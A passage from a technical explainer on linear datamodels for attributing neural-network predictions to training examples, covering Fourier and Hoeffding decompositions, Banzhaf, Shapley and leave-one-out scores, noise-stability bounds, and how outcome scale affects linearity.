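An ℓ1 penalty, λ Σ_i |θ_i|, moves each coefficient towards zero by λ / (2p(1−p)) and sets any coefficient smaller than this in magnitude to zero. The remaining coefficients keep their order, but their ratios change.

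With λ = 0.02 and p = 1/2, both penalties reduce the coefficient of each cat photograph from 0.5 to 0.46. At p = 0.9, the coefficient without a penalty is 0.1. The ℓ2 penalty reduces it to 0.08, while the ℓ1 penalty reduces it to zero, because it now subtracts up to 0.11 from each coefficient. It subtracts more at p = 0.9 because z_i varies less there, so a coefficient of a given size does less to reduce the error. The same λ therefore shrinks coefficients more when p is close to 0 or 1, which is a good reason to choose λ separately for each subset size.

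These formulas describe a fit to unlimited data, for which any penalty makes the predictions worse. With a limited number of runs, an ℓ1 penalty helps by removing small, mostly spurious coefficients, but it also removes real effects that are spread thinly over many examples.

### The same outcome at other inclusion probabilities

For the two photographs, the coefficient of each is 1 − p, and the linear part explains a share 2(1−p)/(2−p) of the variance.

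| Inclusion probability p | Coefficient of each photograph | Variance of the outcome | Mean squared error of the best linear function | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1539 | 0.0081 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.0625 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0099 | 0.0081 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 2% |

The outcome function is the same in every row. At p = 0.1, the two photographs rarely appear together, so their redundancy hardly matters and a sum works well. At p = 0.9, at least one of them is present 99% of the time, so the outcome differs only in the rare subsets that contain neither.

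The mean squared error is the same at 0.1 and 0.9, although the explained share falls from 95% to 18%. The error is also much smaller at 0.9 than at 0.5, even though the explained share is higher at 0.5. The two measures can disagree because the explained share depends on how large the error is relative to the outcome's variance. At p = 0.9, the best linear function predicts 0.81 for neither photograph, 0.91 for one and 1.01 for both. These predictions are close to the truth on 99 subsets out of 100, so the average error is tiny. But the prediction for subsets with neither photograph is very misleading, because the true outcome there is 0.

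The pattern reverses when the network needs both photographs, so that f = z_1 z_2. The linear part then explains 95% of the variance at p = 0.9 and 18% at p = 0.1. This share is independent of p only if f is exactly linear. For any other f, whether the outcome is approximately linear depends on the sampling distribution as well as on f, so the claim is incomplete without the value of p.

Even the sign of an interaction can depend on p. Marichal and Mathonet work through a majority vote among three players. In training, this could be a test image that networks classify correctly if at least two of three related images are in the training set. For any two of these images, the average interaction is 1 − 2p. At p = 0.1, the third image is usually missing, so both of the others are needed and the interaction is 0.8. At p = 0.9, the third is usually present, so either of the others is enough and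 the interaction is −0.8. At p = 1/2, the two cases cancel and the degree-2 weight is zero, although a quarter of the variance is still at degree 3.

Saunshi and colleagues list this dependence on p as a limitation of the method. An arbitrary f could behave very differently at p = 0.5 and p = 0.6, but they expect that a trained network would probably not change much if its training set grew by 20%. That is plausible for the outcome but less so for the coefficients. For instance, the coefficient of each of the ten interchangeable planes is (1−p)^9, which falls from about 0.002 at p = 0.5 to about 0.0003 at p = 0.6, while the outcome stays almost exactly 1.

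### Banzhaf values, Shapley values and leave-one-out

Researchers who want to price or rank data often use scores from cooperative game theory, which are closely related to θ_i. Let each example i have its own inclusion probability p_i, and let F(p_1, …, p_N) be the mean outcome. Game theorists call F the multilinear extension of f. Marichal and Mathonet prove that θ_i is the partial derivative of F with respect to p_i, evaluated where all the probabilities equal p. For the two photographs, F = p_1 + p_2 − p_1 p_2. The derivative with respect to p_1 is 1 − p_2, which gives θ_1 = 1 − p as before.

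Written out over subsets, the coefficient is

θ_i(p) = Σ_S p^|S| (1−p)^(N−1−|S|) [f(S with i) − f(S)],

where S runs over all subsets of the other N − 1 examples and |S| is the size of S. Different values of p give different weights to small and large subsets.

**The Banzhaf value** is θ_i at p = 1/2, where every subset has the same weight. It began as a measure of voting power, defined as the share of coalitions in which adding a voter's vote turns defeat into victory. Marichal and Mathonet credit Hammer and Holzman with showing that Banzhaf values are the coefficients of the best linear approximation when all coalitions count equally. In a large pool, nearly all subsets contain about half the pool, so "all subsets" in effect means subsets of about that size.

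**The Shapley value** is the average of θ_i(p) over p from 0 to 1. Integrating a size-k subset's weight over p gives k!(N−1−k)!/N!. This is the weight in the usual definition, which gives every size from 0 to N − 1 the same total weight and divides it equally among the subsets of that size.

**The leave-one-out score** is the outcome on the full pool minus the outcome on the pool without example i. It is the limit of θ_i(p) as p approaches 1, because all the weight then falls on the subset S that contains every example except i.

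Each cat photograph has θ = 1 − p, so the three scores are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. The next table adds the ten interchangeable planes and the majority of three.

| Score | Each of two interchangeable examples | Each of ten interchangeable examples | Each of three examples, any two of which suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf value (p = 1/2) | 1/2 | 1/512 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value (average over p) | 1/2 | 1/10 | 1/3 |
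| Leave-one-out (p → 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Leave-one-out gives zero to every example here, although removing all of them would change the outcome from 1 to 0. The Shapley values in each column add up to 1, the difference between the outcome on the full pool and on the empty set. This follows from the derivative formula. If all the inclusion probabilities rise together, the mean outcome rises at a rate equal to the sum of the θ_i(p), so integrating from p = 0 to p = 1 gives the total rise. Game theorists call adding up to the total in this way efficiency, and it makes the Shapley value attractive for dividing a payment. *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) reports the counterargument that efficiency matters little in machine learning, because many uses, such as finding bad data, need only a ranking.

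The Fourier coefficients at p = 1/2 show where the scores part ways. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, a method for explaining a language model's output by masking parts of its input, list the conversions. In the notation used here, they are

- Banzhaf value: 2c_i
- Shapley value: 2 Σ c_S / |S|, over all sets S that contain i and have an odd number of members

and the expression for influence above gives leave-one-out as 2 Σ c_S over all sets S that contain i. Pairs therefore have no effect on the difference between the Banzhaf and Shapley values, which explains why the two agree for the photographs, where nothing is above degree 2. Leave-one-out includes every interaction at full strength. For a cat photograph it is 2(1/4 − 1/4) = 0, as the interaction exactly cancels the average influence.

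Retraining noise also affects the scores differently. Leave-one-out compares just two training sets, so noise in either outcome directly changes the score. The Banzhaf value weights all subsets equally. Wang and Jia prove that, among scores whose weights depend only on subset size, the Banzhaf value withstands the largest worst-case disturbance of the outcomes before two clearly different examples can swap order. They also estimated the scores of CIFAR-10 images five times with different seeds, using a network's accuracy on held-out data as the outcome. The average rank correlation between repetitions was 0.86 for Banzhaf values, 0.04 for Shapley values and 0.001 for leave-one-out.

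A stable ranking is not necessarily the most useful one. When Wang and Jia used the scores to find mislabelled examples in 13 datasets, Banzhaf values did best on six, Shapley values or a related score on six others, and leave-one-out on one.

Wang and Jia estimate Banzhaf values by the same difference of means that Feldman and Zhang used. This method can also estimate other scores in the class that Wang and Jia consider, contrary to their claim. For example, if we draw subsets with p = 0.9, it estimates θ_i at 0.9, whose weights also depend only on subset size. The Shapley value is harder to estimate because it mixes all values of p, and runs with very small or very large p need heavy weights to make up for how rarely they include or omit a given example.

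### The older decomposition in statistics

This expansion is a special case of the Hoeffding decomposition, also called the Efron–Stein decomposition, which statisticians had long before anyone applied the expansion to training sets. The decomposition goes back to Wassily Hoeffding's 1948 work on averages over pairs and larger groups of observations. Bradley Efron and Charles Stein used it in 1981 to study the jackknife, which estimates the variance of a statistic by leaving out one observation at a time.

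Let f be any function with finite variance of independent random quantities X_1, …, X_N, which could be incomes or heights instead of zeros and ones. The decomposition builds f from conditional averages:

- constant: E[f]
- piece for X_i: E[f | X_i] − E[f]
- piece for X_i and X_j: E[f | X_i, X_j] − E[f | X_i] − E[f | X_j] + E[f]

and so on for larger groups. Each piece after the constant averages to zero over any one of its variables, so the pieces are uncorrelated and their variances add up. When X_i is the inclusion variable z_i, a function of z_i with mean zero has only two values and must be a multiple of u_i. The piece for a set S is then c_S u_S, and the Hoeffding decomposition is the Fourier expansion. For the photographs at p = 1/2, the mean outcome is 1 if the first is present, 1/2 if it is absent, and 3/4 overall. The piece for the first photograph is therefore +1/4 or −1/4, which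 is u_1/4.

The constant and the single-variable pieces together form the Hájek projection, named after Jaroslav Hájek, who used it in the 1960s to study statistics based on ranks. It is the sum of single-variable functions that is closest to f. These functions can be curved when the variables are incomes, but every function of a variable that takes only the values zero and one is linear, so the Hájek projection of a training outcome is the best linear datamodel.

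Hoeffding and Hájek wanted to show that complicated statistics are approximately normally distributed in large samples. The projection is a sum of independent terms, so the central limit theorem applies to it. They then had to use the form of the particular statistic to prove that the remainder has negligible variance. Nobody has such a proof for the margin of a trained network. The projection exists for every f, but whether it accounts for most of the variance depends on the outcome and has to be argued or measured separately.

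Efron and Stein also proved an upper bound on the variance of f. For each variable, take the 
average variance that comes from redrawing it while the others stay fixed. The sum of these averages is at least the variance of f, because it counts the variance of each degree-k Fourier term k times, once for each member of its subset. For the photographs at p = 1/2, the sum is 1/8 + 2 × 1/16 = 1/4, while the variance is 3/16. The difference, 1/16, is the error of the best linear function. If f has terms of degree 3 or higher, the difference is larger than the error, so it is still an upper bound on the error.

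### Subsets of a fixed size

The theory of Saunshi and colleagues assumes independent draws, but their experiments, like those of Ilyas and colleagues, used subsets of a fixed size. For p = 1/2, Saunshi and colleagues trained on exactly 5,000 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. With a fixed size, the correlation between two inclusion variables is −1/(N−1), and the centred variables add up to zero, so any one of them can be calculated from the rest. Products of these variables are no longer orthogonal, and the expansion is no longer unique. One can still split f into uncorrelated parts of degree 0, 1, 2 and so on, so the weight at each degree is still well defined, but these parts no longer give a unique coefficient for each set of examples.

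The coefficients also change meaning when the subset size is fixed, because adding an example means removing another. The mean outcome with example i minus the mean outcome without it is then the average effect of swapping i in for a random other example.

The difference is easy to see in a small pool of the two cat photographs and two irrelevant images, when we train on exactly two of the four. The outcome is 1 for five of the six possible training sets. The difference of means is 1/3 for each photograph and −1/3 for each irrelevant image. The irrelevant images have negative values only because they take up places that a photograph of the cat could have had.

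Least squares gives coefficients of 1/4 for the photographs and −1/4 for the irrelevant images if the coefficients must add up to zero. Adding 1/4 to all four and subtracting 1/2 from the constant leaves every prediction unchanged and gives 1/2, 1/2, 0 and 0, the same coefficients as for independent draws at p = 1/2. The linear part explains 60% of the variance, compared with 67% for independent draws. In a pool of 50,000, the differences from independent draws are tiny, and each irrelevant image would have a difference of means of about −0.00002. An ℓ1 penalty also determines which version of the coefficients to report, because it favors the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. That sum is smallest when the median coefficient is zero, so in a large pool of mostly irrelevant examples, the irrelevant ones get zero.

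Fixed-size subsets can show which examples are worth more than others, but unlike independent draws, they can't show what an average extra example is worth, however large the pool is. Suppose the outcome depends only on the number of training examples and improves as that number grows. Independent draws produce subsets of slightly different sizes, so every example gets the same positive coefficient. With a fixed size, the outcome never varies, so the penalised coefficients are all zero. This omission seems to have mattered little for the margins that Ilyas and colleagues studied, since removing images with coefficients of zero hardly changed those margins.

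## Why is the linear part often so large?

The Fourier expansion shows which part of an outcome a linear function captures, but not how large that part is. If the outcomes on the 2^N subsets were unrelated random numbers, all the Fourier coefficients would have the same expected square, and the N linear terms would carry about N/2^N of the variance. With 20 examples, that is about 0.002%. The linear part is often far larger for trained networks. One possible reason is that most examples have small effects that act through an average. Another is that training is stable, so similar subsets give similar outcomes. Researchers' use of the margin to measure outcomes may also contribute, since it could be an unusually favourable scale.

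### Effects that act through an average

Suppose the outcome depends on the training subset only through s, the share of the pool that it contains, and that f = s². Doubling the share quadruples the outcome, so f is not linear. At p = 1/2, each z_i equals 1/2 + u_i/2, and substituting this gives

f = 1/4 + 1/(4N) + (1/(2N)) Σ_i u_i + (1/(2N²)) Σ_{i<j} u_i u_j.

The N linear coefficients are each 1/(2N), so B_1 = 1/(4N). The N(N−1)/2 pair coefficients are each 1/(2N²), so B_2 = (N−1)/(8N³), or roughly 1/(8N²). The linear weight falls like 1/N and the pair weight like 1/N², and their ratio is

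B_2/B_1 = (N−1)/(2N²).

At N = 100 the ratio is 0.5%, so a linear function explains 99.5% of the variance. The share s has a standard deviation of 0.05, and about 95% of random subsets contain between 40% and 60% of the pool. Over that range, f rises from 0.16 to 0.36 and stays within 0.01 of its tangent. A linear function fitted to such subsets is badly wrong far outside the range. It predicts about −0.25 for the empty set and 0.75 for the full pool, where the true values are 0 and 1.

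f is close to linear even though it consists almost entirely of interactions. Multiplied out, s² is a sum of products z_i z_j, and the linear part of a single product of two different variables accounts for only two-thirds of its variance at p = 1/2. But z_1 z_2 equals (1 + u_1 + u_2 + u_1 u_2)/4, and example 1 belongs to 99 such pairs. Their contributions to the coefficient of u_1 add up, while only one pair contributes to the coefficient of u_1 u_2. The variance depends on the squares of the coefficients, which makes the difference much larger.

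This works only because the interactions all have the same sign. If each pair's product had a random sign, the contributions to u_1 would mostly cancel, and the linear part would account for about two-thirds of the variance at any pool size. So besides being many and small, the effects have to be mostly in the same direction, as they are when they act through an average.

For any smooth function φ(s), a Taylor expansion around s = p gives

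B_2/B_1 ≈ (φ″/φ′)² × p(1−p)/(2N),

where φ′ and φ″ are the slope and curvature at p. If the examples have unequal weights w_i that add up to 1, then 1/Σw_i² takes the place of N. It acts as the effective number of examples, and it is small if a few examples have most of the weight.

The formula fails when the slope is zero. For example, networks might do best on a certain test image when cats and dogs are equally common in the training data, so that the outcome is minus the squared difference between the shares of cats and of dogs. If the pool has as many cats as dogs, the typical random half is balanced, and at p = 1/2 the linear part is exactly zero. But the variance of such an outcome is only of order 1/N², so if the outcome also depends on anything else with an ordinary slope, the linear part dominates again.

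Rare test cases are a more serious problem. If an outcome depends equally on four training images, the effective number of examples is four, even in a pool of 50,000. The ratio of pair weight to linear weight is then still only 9% for the squared share, but an outcome that depends on so few examples is unlikely to curve gently. For the two near-identical cat photographs, one-third of the variance in the outcome is nonlinear at p = 1/2. For the ten interchangeable planes, of which any one is enough, the linear part explains just 1% of the variance, because the outcome jumps from 0 to 1 when the first plane is included and doesn't change as more are added.

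When a test outcome depends on a single training example, a linear function fits it exactly, because every function of one zero-or-one variable is linear. Most of the test images in Feldman and Zhang's ImageNet pairs were paired with only one memorised training example. The argument is weakest for test cases that depend on more than one training example but not on many.

One way to test the argument is to build a pool with only a few large units. Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* by including or omitting whole groups of training examples. In one task, a small transformer learned to carry out chains of arithmetic steps, such as adding 4, then 7, then 3. Some of the 24 groups taught the same step and were redundant, while others taught different steps that had to be combined to answer a question. The researchers trained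 a transformer from scratch for each subset of groups.

A linear function fitted to 1,024 subsets had a normalised squared error of 0.669 on new subsets. If the error was normalised by the variance, as is usual, the function explained only about a third of the variance. The error with 512 subsets was 0.687, so doubling the number of subsets barely helped. Retraining noise cannot be the main reason for the error, because a model with interactions reached 0.071 on the same data.

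Heidari and colleagues designed this task to have strong interactions. In its idealised form, a question needs two steps, and any one of three groups can teach each step. At p = 1/2, a linear function would explain 40% of the variance of that outcome. In an experiment closer to ordinary practice, they fine-tuned the language model Qwen2-7B on different selections of examples about sport and music, and the linear function explained 58% of the variance on held-out selections. Some of the remaining 42% may be retraining noise or error in the coefficients. Both results fit the argument about averages, which gives no reason to expect linearity when a few large units make up the whole pool.

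### What statistical theory assumes and proves

Statisticians have long studied estimators that behave like averages. Suppose we compute an estimate T from r independent observations. It is asymptotically linear if

T = μ_r + (1/r) Σ ψ(observation) + R,

where μ_r is the mean of T, ψ gives the contribution of a single observation, and R is a remainder that becomes negligible compared with the sum as r grows. If we train on subsets of fixed size r from a pool, this is a linear datamodel in which example i has the coefficient ψ_i/r. The variance of the sum shrinks like 1/r, and that of the remainder has to shrink faster. An outcome with this property would therefore become more and more linear as the training set grew.

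Li (2026), in *Generalized Deep Regression for Repeated Measurements*, states this condition for neural networks trained on random subsamples of people or other units, each measured several times, but assumes it rather than proving it. For individual networks, Li proves only bounds on their average error over all inputs, whereas a datamodel concerns one input, such as one photograph of a cat. A small average error doesn't guarantee a small error at that input because, as Li points out, a function can have a tall spike at one point while its average squared size is close to zero.

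The assumption may also fail for single training runs, because Li's remainder includes the randomness of training. Vary and colleagues estimate that this randomness affects the outcome more than the choice of subset does on CIFAR-10. Averaging over seeds removes this objection, but the averaged outcome could still contain large interactions.

More is known about ensembles, which average the predictions of many networks trained on different subsamples. *Inference for Deep Neural Network Estimators in Generalized Nonparametric Models* (Meng and Li, 2025) uses the Hoeffding decomposition to put confidence intervals around these averages, such as an intensive-care patient's predicted risk of readmission. *U-learning for Prediction Inference via Combinatory Multi-Subsampling* (2024) gives conditions under which the ensemble's prediction is approximately normal in large samples. Both papers rely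 on the fact that averaging over subsamples suppresses interactions.

If each network trains on r of n observations, averaging over all possible subsamples multiplies the variance at degree k by at most (r/n)^k. With r/n = 1/10, the linear part shrinks to a tenth and the pair part to less than a hundredth. If half of a single network's variance is linear and half comes from pairs, pairs account for at most 9% of the ensemble's variance. These variances are over random draws of the observations, not over subsets of a fixed pool, but the decomposition is the same. This reduction doesn't apply to a datamodel, because it predicts the outcome of training on one particular subset, and averaging over seeds doesn't change the subset.

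The nearest-neighbour rule predicts the label of the training example closest to the test point. *Jackknife Variance Estimation for Hájek-Dominated Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) proves that the linear part dominates when we average this rule over subsamples that are a vanishing fraction of the data. A single fit doesn't become linear even in an enormous pool, because its prediction still depends on a handful of examples. When p = 1/2, the closest example in the pool decides the prediction half the time, the next closest a quarter of the time, and so on. If the labels are pure noise with variance 1, a short calculation gives the prediction an average variance of 2/3 over subsets of a large pool. The linear part accounts for 4/9, which is two-thirds of the total.

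Deep networks probably lie between a smooth average and a nearest-neighbour rule. Meng and Li, at least, reject some leave-one-out methods for networks because the methods' estimates "depend heavily on individual samples".

Li's method for estimating the ensemble's uncertainty uses the same data as a datamodel, namely the predictions of many networks and the units each was trained on. It computes the covariance between each unit's inclusion and the prediction, which is p(1−p)θ_i apart from a small correction for the fixed subset size. The sum of the squared covariances over all units, suitably scaled, estimates the variance of the ensemble's prediction. Li proves that this works under asymptotic linearity, provided that the number of networks grows faster than the number of units.

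### Noise stability

Saunshi and colleagues instead asked how similar the outcomes are on two overlapping subsets, an approach that needs no assumption about averages. To make a pair of ρ-correlated subsets, they draw z with inclusion probability p. For each example, they copy its status into z′ with probability ρ, and otherwise draw the status afresh with the same p. The subsets are identical at ρ = 1 and independent at ρ = 0. At p = 1/2 and ρ = 0.9, about 5% of the examples are in one subset but not the other.

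The noise stability is the average product of the two outcomes,

h(ρ) = E[f(z) f(z′)].

For a single example, the average of u_i(z) u_i(z′) is ρ, because the two variables are equal with probability ρ and otherwise independent. For a set S of k examples, the average of u_S(z) u_S(z′) is ρ^k, and for two different sets it is zero. Putting the Fourier expansion of f into both places leaves

h(ρ) = B_0 + B_1 ρ + B_2 ρ² + … + B_N ρ^N.

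Interactions therefore fade faster than linear effects as the subsets become less alike. At ρ = 0.9, the correlation between the outcomes is 0.9 if all the variance is linear, 0.81 if it all comes from interactions between pairs, and 0.59 if it all comes from interactions among groups of five.

To get a bound on the nonlinear part, let h̄(ρ) = h(ρ)/h(1), where h(1) is the sum of all the weights. In h(ρ), the terms of degree 0 and 1 contribute at most B_0 + B_1, and the terms of degree 2 and above contribute at most ρ² times their total weight. Rearranging gives

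(B_2 + B_3 + … + B_N)/h(1) ≤ (1 − h̄(ρ))/(1 − ρ²).

If the stability is close to 1, the nonlinear weight must therefore be a small fraction of h(1). The bound is useful because computing it requires only pairs of retrainings, without a regression on thousands of inclusion variables.

Saunshi and colleagues measured the stability h̄ at a small ρ for 1,000 test examples. It was above 0.9 for about 44% of them, which at face value suggests that at most about a tenth of the outcome is nonlinear for those examples. Stability was low for examples with margins near zero.

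### The squared mean in the normalisation

However, h(1) includes B_0, the squared mean of the outcome, and Saunshi and colleagues do not mention subtracting the mean in the appendix that describes their experiment. A linear function can match the mean with its constant term, whatever its other coefficients are. If the mean is large, the nonlinear part can be a small fraction of h(1) and still account for most of the variance.

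The following arithmetic is not from their paper. If an outcome has a mean of 5, so that B_0 = 25, and B_1 = B_2 = 1 with nothing above degree 2, then the normalised stability at ρ = 0.05 is (25 + 0.05 + 0.0025)/27 = 0.93. The bound then limits the nonlinear weight to 7.2% of h(1). This is correct, since the true figure is 3.7%, but half of the outcome's variance is nonlinear.

The remedy is to subtract the mean from the outcome first. Let h̄_c(ρ) be the stability of the centred outcome divided by its variance, which is simply the correlation between the outcomes on the two subsets. If a share b of the variance is nonlinear, the linear part contributes ρ(1 − b) to this correlation, and the nonlinear part contributes at most ρ²b. Therefore

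b ≤ (ρ − h̄_c(ρ))/(ρ − ρ²).

In the example, h̄_c(0.05) = 0.02625, and the bound is exactly one-half. The bound equals the true share whenever there are no terms above degree 2. For the two cat photographs at p = 1/2, the correlation at ρ = 0.5 is 0.417, and the bound and the true share are both one-third.

The next table applies both bounds at ρ = 0.05 to four outcomes that all have a variance of 2.

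| Squared mean | Linear variance | Pair variance | Normalised stability | Original bound (share of h(1)) | Centred bound (share of variance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2 | 0 | 0.930 | 7.1% | 0% |
| 25 | 1 | 1 | 0.928 | 7.2% | 50% |
| 25 | 0 | 2 | 0.926 | 7.4% | 100% |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.050 | 95.2% | 0% |

The first three outcomes range from perfectly linear to entirely nonlinear, yet their normalised stabilities are almost the same. The last outcome is as linear as the first, but its stability is tiny because its mean is zero. At small ρ, the uncentred measure depends almost entirely on the size of the mean relative to the standard deviation across subsets. It exceeds 0.9 when the mean is at least about three times that standard deviation.

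The 44% figure is therefore mostly a count of examples whose average outcome is far from zero relative to how much the outcome varies. If the outcome is the margin, this is also enough to explain the low stability of examples with margins near zero. The experiment can't tell us whether these outcomes are linear, because two nearly independent subsets will give similar outcomes whenever both outcomes are close to a large mean.

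The theorem is correct, and a larger ρ makes the comparison more informative. Estimating the nonlinear weight directly also avoids the problem. Karchmer and colleagues do this by subtracting the squared mean and the linear weight from h(1). Dividing the result by the variance gives the share of the variance that a linear function doesn't explain.

At small ρ, estimating the centred bound precisely takes many pairs of subsets. At ρ = 0.05, a linear outcome has a correlation of 0.05 between the two subsets, and an outcome that is half linear and half due to pairs has a correlation of 0.026. Estimating the correlation with a standard error of 0.005, so that the two can be told apart, takes about 40,000 pairs of subsets, even without retraining noise. At ρ = 0.5, the correlations are 0.5 and 0.375, which are much easier to distinguish. However, the bound is looser at this larger ρ when interactions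 involve three or more examples. If all the variance came from triples, the bound at ρ = 0.5 would be 150%.

### Margins, probabilities and losses

Some nonlinearity arises because the outcome has a floor or a ceiling, not because of how training examples combine. A probability can't exceed 1, so if one training image raises the probability of the correct label from 0.5 to 0.95, the next can add at most 0.05, even if it provides equally good evidence.

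Saunshi and colleagues describe this with a sigmoid model, in which the probability of the correct label is

q(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−(a + Σ_i b_i z_i))).

The odds, q/(1 − q), are then exp(a + Σ_i b_i z_i), and taking the logarithm gives

log(q/(1 − q)) = a + Σ_i b_i z_i.

The log-odds are exactly linear in the included examples, so a linear fit to them has no error at any p. The probability is an S-shaped function of the log-odds and flattens near 0 and 1.

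Suppose the log-odds are 0 without either of two training images, and each image adds 3. The loss in the table is −log q, the usual training loss for classifiers.

| Images included | Log-odds | Probability of the correct label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| One | 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 |
| Both | 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

The first image raises the probability by 0.453 and the second by 0.045. At p = 1/2, the interaction accounts for 25% of the variance of the probability and 27% of the variance of the loss, but none of the variance of the log-odds.

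The loss is closer to linear if the model starts out wrong. If the log-odds are −6 without the images, −3 with one and 0 with both, the interaction still accounts for 25% of the variance of the probability but only 0.6% of the variance of the loss. When the correct label is improbable, the loss, −log q, nearly equals minus the log-odds. This may be one reason why a linear approximation of the loss can work for language models, which often give the correct next word a low probability. Khaddaj and colleagues approximate the loss this way for image classifiers as well. Under this model, the loss should be more curved than the margin on images that a classifier already gets right with confidence.

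If a network turns its logits into probabilities with a softmax, the margin equals the log-odds when there are two classes. With ten classes, the log-odds are lower than the margin by at most log 9, about 2.2, and the difference is small if one wrong class has a much higher logit than the others. The margin has a kink where the highest-scoring wrong class changes from one subset to another, say from "dog" to "deer", so it needn't be linear even if every logit is.

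The regressions of Ilyas and colleagues predicted the margin much better than the right-or-wrong score. This also suggests that scale matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of scale, because the right-or-wrong score has only two values, which least squares is not designed to handle, even without saturation. A cleaner test would compare the average margin with the average probability on the same networks, after removing the retraining noise from both.

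Changing the scale also can't remove the nonlinearity that some kinds of redundancy cause. With the two near-identical photographs, including one gives the same outcome as including both on any scale, so the nonlinear share at p = 1/2 is always one-third. If a second copy of an image adds nothing to the network's log-odds, the log-odds are as nonlinear as the probability.

### What remains unexplained

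The sigmoid model assumes that evidence from different training examples adds up in the log-odds. That would be natural if the examples were independent pieces of evidence and the network weighed them correctly, but nothing in the model shows that gradient descent on a deep network does this. The model does explain why the probability is nonlinear in the training subset when the log-odds are linear.

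Noise stability doesn't explain the large linear part either. The function h(ρ) contains the same weights B_k as the Fourier expansion, so saying that the centred stability is high relative to ρ is another way of saying that the linear part is large. One would still have to explain why training on a slightly different subset changes the margin in proportion to the number of changed examples.

The argument about averages gives a mechanism that doesn't require thousands of relevant examples. With 40 equally important images and an outcome like the squared share, pairs would have only 1.2% as much weight as the linear part. Small numbers matter because, in the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues, removing fewer than 40 chosen training images flipped the prediction for a fifth of the CIFAR-10 test images. Those test images could still have nearly linear margins, but only if two assumptions about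 the deep network hold: the margin curves gently as the chosen training images are removed, and the interactions among those training images mostly have the same sign.

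## How is the accuracy of a linear approximation measured?

One can measure how well the best possible linear function of the training subset predicts an outcome, such as a network's margin, and how well the scores from a particular attribution method predict it. The first accuracy depends on the outcome and on how one draws the subsets. The second also depends on the method, which can return poor scores even for an outcome that is almost exactly linear. If no linear function predicts the outcome well, even the best possible scores will predict it poorly.

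One way to measure how good the best linear function is would be to fit one and test it on new subsets. Its squared error against single training runs is the sum of the weight at degree 2 and above, the retraining noise, and the error from the fitted coefficients. One can estimate the noise by training twice on the same subsets, then subtract it. The coefficient error is harder to remove because it shrinks only with more training runs, and until then it can be mistaken for nonlinearity.

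### Measuring the nonlinear part without a regression

Saunshi and colleagues found a way to estimate the nonlinear weight without estimating any coefficients. Their algorithm uses the noise stability h(ρ), which is the average product of the outcomes on two ρ-correlated subsets and equals B_0 + B_1ρ + B_2ρ² + ⋯. At ρ = 1 this is the sum of all the weights, so the weight at degree 2 and above is h(1) − B_0 − B_1. The algorithm estimates these three numbers as follows.

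1. Choose a few small values of ρ, such as 0, 0.1 and 0.2. For each value, draw many ρ-correlated pairs of subsets, train on both subsets in each pair, and average the products of the outcomes. Do the same at ρ = 1, where the two subsets are identical.
2. Fit a polynomial of low degree, usually 2, to these averages by least squares. Its coefficients may not be negative, because every B_k is a sum of squares.
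3. Take the polynomial's constant and its coefficient of ρ as estimates of B_0 and B_1, and subtract both from the estimate of h(1).

For the two near-identical cat photographs at p = 1/2, the exact values are h(0) = 0.5625, h(0.1) = 0.5756 and h(0.2) = 0.5900. The parabola through these points is 0.5625 + 0.125ρ + 0.0625ρ². Since h(1) = 0.75, the nonlinear weight is 0.75 − 0.5625 − 0.125 = 0.0625, which matches the 1/16 from the Fourier expansion.

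When the averages are estimated rather than exact, B_1 is hard to compute accurately because it is the slope of h at zero, and h barely changes between ρ = 0 and ρ = 0.2. If each of the three averages has an independent error of size δ, the slope of the parabola has an error of about 2.5δ/ρ. A larger ρ reduces this error, but the parabola omits the terms of degree 3 and above, which adds an error to the slope that grows like ρ². Keeping both errors below ε requires a ρ of about √ε and a δ of about ε^1.5. Since δ shrinks like one over the square root of the number of retrainings, the algorithm requires on the order of 1/ε³ retrainings.

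Saunshi and colleagues prove this for bounded outcomes. They say a regression needs on the order of N/ε² training runs in general, or S log N/ε² if only S of the examples matter. If N = 50,000 and ε = 0.1, then 1/ε³ is 1,000 and N/ε² is five million, ignoring the unknown constants. The advantage shrinks as ε does, because 1/ε³ grows faster than 1/ε².

They tested the algorithm on their pool of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. At each of three small values of ρ, they drew 600 pairs of subsets and trained ten networks on every subset, which made 12,000 networks for each ρ. The estimated nonlinear weight was less than 0.1 of h(1) for almost half of 1,000 test images. Using a polynomial of degree 3 hardly changed the estimates. Halving the values of ρ changed them more, and the new estimates had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the original ones.

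This result is weaker evidence of linearity than it seems, because h(1) includes the squared mean, so 0.1 of h(1) can be a large share of the variance. A rough calculation also suggests that 600 pairs are too few to estimate that share. For an outcome with its mean subtracted, the average of 600 products at a small ρ has a standard error of about 4% of the variance. Fitting a parabola through the points at ρ = 0, 0.1 and 0.2 then gives B_1 an error of about 100% of the variance. Saunshi and colleagues also included the point at ρ = 1, which reduces the error to roughly a third of the variance but makes the estimate more sensitive to terms above degree 2. Reducing the error to 5% of the variance with this fit would take about 30,000 pairs at each ρ.

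Retraining noise can also bias the algorithm's estimate of nonlinearity. At ρ = 1, the two outcomes in each product should come from networks trained with different seeds. Squaring a single outcome averaged over R seeds instead raises h(1) by the noise variance divided by R, and the algorithm counts this increase as nonlinearity. If the noise variance is 3.4 times the variance between subsets, as on CIFAR-10, squaring ten-seed averages would make a perfectly linear outcome look about 25% nonlinear.

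### Checking scores that someone else computed

Karchmer and colleagues use the algorithm to check the scores reported by their imagined company, which might halve them all to save on payments for data, or slightly raise those of contributors it favours. An outsider can't detect this from the prediction error alone. If the error is 0.22, that could be the lowest error any linear function can achieve, or honestly reported scores could have had an error of 0.022.

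The outsider, who can retrain only a few times, therefore has to check how far the error of the supplied scores exceeds the smallest achievable error. This gap is p(1−p) Σ_i (θ′_i − θ_i)², where θ′_i are the supplied scores and θ_i are the best coefficients, so it is small only if the two sets are close overall.

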